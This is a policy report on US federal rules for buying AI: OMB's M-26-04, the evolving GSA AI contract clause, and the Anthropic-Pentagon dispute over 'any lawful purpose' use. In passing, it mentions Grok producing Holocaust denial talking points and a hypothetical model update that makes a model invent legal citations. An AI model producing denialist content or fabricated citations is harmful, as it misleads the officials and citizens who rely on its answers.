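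Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that vendors should not evaluate themselves and that OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards they provide. Her criticism of the cards is sound, because a vendor could satisfy the request with a vague one. M-26-04 does not require independent tests, but it supplements M-25-22, so agencies must still do the testing that the earlier memorandum requires.

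Hickok's main example is Grok. Her group and others warned OMB that the model's output, including Holocaust denial talking points, violated the order. Kratsios told senators that the order was meant to prevent this kind of behaviour, and that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action, and USAi was offering Grok in November. xAI may have corrected the faults, and the versions it supplies to the government may differ from its public chatbot. M-26-04 does not require agencies to publish the test results that would show whether either is true.

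## What terms must AI vendors accept from GSA?

A vendor that signs a contract containing the GSA AI clause must protect government data, make reasonable efforts to have its model answer factual questions accurately, and warn the government if a change makes the model materially worse. The government may test the model and suspend its use at any time. GSA's first draft, dated 6 March 2026, would have gone further by banning foreign AI and letting the government use a model for any lawful purpose. The government had just broken with Anthropic over that same demand for any lawful use. GSA's public documentation does not show whether the contracts behind USAi's models contain the clause.

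### Three versions

GSA planned to add the March draft to its Multiple Award Schedule contracts that spring. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), from the law firm Burr & Forman, called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' duties when they use AI in federal work. A notice from GSA (2026) invited comments until 3 April. GSA then rewrote the clause and published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The second draft had received more than 75 comments by August.

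GSA issued the final wording on 28 September as a class deviation, by adding it to a memo called *RGO-2026-01* (2026). Contracting staff had to use it in new contracts from 19 October and may add it to existing ones. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to bring it into the Schedule on 6 November. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, so the wording may change again.

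The table compares the three versions. Details of the June draft come from the law firms Alston & Bird, Crowell & Moring (*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*) and Jenner & Block (*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). Details of the issued clause come from Will and Wiley.

| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
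| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those where an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must maximise their use of American models | Terms on origin and foreign control, with relief for some open models |
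| Accuracy and bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Unbiased AI principles retained | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a set percentage of the contract's value | Up to 25% of the affected order |
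| Suppliers bound | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |

Contractors had worried about how the clause would affect their own use of AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft's broad language could discourage its members from adopting AI at all. GSA largely met this objection. Under the issued clause, a company that uses a chatbot to draft its invoices is normally exempt, provided the government neither receives nor uses the chatbot.

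### Accuracy and ideology

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copies both unbiased AI principles from the president's order almost word for word. It restores the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion that OMB had left out of M-26-04.

GSA had removed most of this by September, including the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must now use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure their LLMs to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", the order's phrase without the word "historical". They must still supply documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles if the government asks.

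A duty to make reasonable efforts applies to the vendor's process, so one wrong answer does not breach it. If a model misdated a treaty, a vendor that regularly tests for factual errors and corrects those it finds could probably defend itself, while one that never tested would have a much weaker case. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty may be stricter. GSA introduced it with a second "must", so it is unclear whether reasonable efforts would satisfy it.

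Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the principles (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually, but that the order limited how far GSA could go. The issued clause covers truth-seeking much better than neutrality, so an agency that relied on it alone might fail to meet the order's requirements unless it added its own terms, as the Energy Department has done.

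Civil liberties groups were partly satisfied. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had objected to the principles in a joint letter with two other groups. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said the scaled-back version would do much less harm, though an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, was more worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase GSA kept from its March version. She supports testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Her concern is reasonable, because the government can suspend a model at any time, and an official could do so over disputed political content without ending the contract.

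### Notice, testing and the cost of failure

Vendors have seven calendar days to report a material change that significantly increases a model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. They must also report a change that degrades performance. If an update caused a model to invent more legal citations, the vendor would have to tell the government within a week. An agency using the model to help decide benefit claims might then need to repeat its impact assessment under M-25-21. The March draft contained much the same duty, with the seven days running from when the vendor identified the change.

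The government can also run its own automated tests. Both drafts let it keep the test questions secret, as M-25-22 requires for independent evaluations, so a vendor might lose a contract over a test it had never seen. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, asked GSA to publish a general description of the benchmarks when it signs a contract, and to give vendors a set period to fix problems before termination. The first request seems a sensible compromise, since vendors could learn which qualities the government measures without seeing the questions. According to Jenner & Block, the June draft required the government to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a vendor.

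The issued clause is stricter about suspension than the drafts were, but it makes the vendor's financial liability more predictable. If an agency ends an order for cause, the vendor's liability for the costs of removing the model and moving the work elsewhere is capped at 25% of the order. If those costs came to $1.4 million on a $4 million order, the vendor would pay $1 million and the agency would pay the other $400,000.

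Basing the liability cap on the order also protects companies with large contracts. In June, GSA proposed capping liability at a percentage of the contract's value, to be set by the contracting officer. If that $4 million order had been part of a $40 million contract with a 10% cap, the vendor could have been liable for up to $4 million, the order's full value.

### Government data

Under the March draft, the government owned everything its employees typed into a model, everything the model produced in reply, and any customised version built for the government. The vendor kept its underlying model but could not use government data to improve AI for other customers or to guide its own advertising and business decisions. It had to restrict and log any human review of the data, and delete the data when the contract ended. GSA also required exports in open formats so that an agency could move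 to another vendor, which was one of the main aims of M-25-22.

Later versions of the terms were easier for vendors to meet. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's protection of contractors' intellectual property (PSC, 2026) but wanted GSA to narrow the ownership terms further. The law firm PilieroMazza noted that a vendor could meet the duty to keep government data separate by maintaining its FedRAMP authorisation, without using dedicated machines. In the issued version, GSA excluded a vendor's own background material from the model outputs that count as government data.

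GSA also added a definition of "government usage context", which closely resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a listening session in July. The definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. For example, a log without prompts might show that one office's use of a translation model had risen tenfold in a week. Together, the entries could suggest that the office had started an investigation, though a single entry would reveal little. Tillipman said the definition made the line clearer, though much work remained.

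### Responsibility for other companies' models

In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even those it had no subcontract with. The June draft divided these companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The contractor had to obtain an attestation from each, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, warned that the terms would reach companies not party to the main contract.

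Technology companies disliked this but disagreed about who should be responsible. BSA, a software industry group, wanted to limit the clause mainly to LLM developers. Nvidia, which publishes open models, argued instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Someone who posts a model online for anyone to download may never see government data or know that an agency is using the model. Nvidia said the June draft would exclude such models from government contracts because their publishers could not meet its terms. Microsoft raised similar concerns about open and third-party models.

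Palantir sells a software platform on which customers can run other companies' models. The company said that holding a platform provider responsible for models it does not control was "fundamentally flawed and irrational," Will reported. It also argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

GSA partly adopted Nvidia's position. Contractors now have to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data, so a developer that just publishes a model should be exempt. GSA conceded less to Palantir, keeping the clause and leaving the main contractor responsible for carrying it out. The contractor must also use "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors, instead of the "due diligence" required by the June draft. Neither Palantir nor Nvidia responded to FedScoop's request for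 comment on the result, and Microsoft declined.

GSA also changed its terms on foreign AI in stages. In March, it turned M-25-22's preference for American AI into a ban on foreign AI, including components developed or controlled by foreign entities. It cited the memorandum only for its definition of American AI. By June, GSA had dropped the ban and returned to a duty to maximise the use of American models.

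Under the issued clause, contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down the supply chain for open-source components or "fully open" models. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data. Few prominent open models meet that standard, because developers usually publish the weights but keep the training data private. GSA calls models released this way "open-weight" and does not exempt them, so it only partly addressed Nvidia's concern.

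### "Any lawful purpose" and the break with Anthropic

The March draft gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The AI could not refuse a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor did not have to retrain its model or alter its weights, but it might have had to remove a filter or an instruction that blocked a lawful request. This is hard to reconcile with M-26-04, under which agencies ask vendors for their acceptable use policies.

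The Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over the same issue. It wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human control, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do for surveillance. Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but argued that the law already set the limits and that a private company should not decide how the military may operate.

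On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule the same day. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage government systems. GSA released its draft clause a week after the order. Burr & Forman introduced the draft as following a "very public breakup", but GSA had dated the text February 2026 and may have started writing it before the order.

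Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order and the Pentagon's designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against protected speech. The injunction did not require any agency to buy Claude. The administration appealed. On 8 April, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend another supply-chain designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law.

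GSA's June draft dropped the broad licence. According to Crowell & Moring, it let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order. Venable (2026), another law firm, considered this much better for vendors but warned that the licence still automatically covered the government's other contractors. Other companies besides Anthropic also had reason to oppose the March wording, so the change is not evidence that GSA was responding to the lawsuit. Will's account of the September changes mentions none to the licence.

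The issued clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A vendor that wants to rule out a particular use would therefore be wise to negotiate that limit into the contract rather than rely on a policy on its website.

GSA and Anthropic were doing business again by September. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, reported on 10 September that Anthropic's OneGov agreement would expire at the end of the month. They agreed on the 40% usage discount in October, and in late November USAi's API listed ten Anthropic models. The discount and the model list do not show whether either side made concessions on surveillance or weapons. GSA's civilian customers may rarely need Claude for such work, which would have made it easier to resume sales without settling the Pentagon dispute.

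### The contracts behind USAi's models

GSA's USAi documentation does not show which contracts GSA uses to pay for the models, or whether each seller is the model's developer, a cloud company or a reseller. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it whether the GSA AI clause applies to a given model on USAi.

It is unclear whether the clause applies even to USAi's first suppliers, because GSA obtained their models in 2025, before it had drafted the clause. Their contracts would include it only if a contracting officer had added it since, or if GSA had bought the models again under new contracts. Its application should be clearer for products sold through the Multiple Award Schedule, which include most OneGov offers, because GSA announced a date for adding the clause to the Schedule.

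Even if the clause is in USAi's contracts, it may not bind every developer. Suppose GSA buys an OpenAI model from a reseller and the model runs on Microsoft's servers. The reseller is the main contractor and would have to pass the clause on to Microsoft, which handles the government's data. OpenAI developed the model but, under the terms of the USAi trial, would not see the prompts or answers. Under the definition that Wiley reports, a company that never handles government data is not a subcontractor, so the reseller would not have to pass the clause on to OpenAI.

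The reseller would then have to notify the government within seven days of a change that made the model less truthful, although OpenAI would probably learn of the change first. To meet that duty reliably, the reseller would need an agreement with OpenAI or Microsoft to be warned in time.
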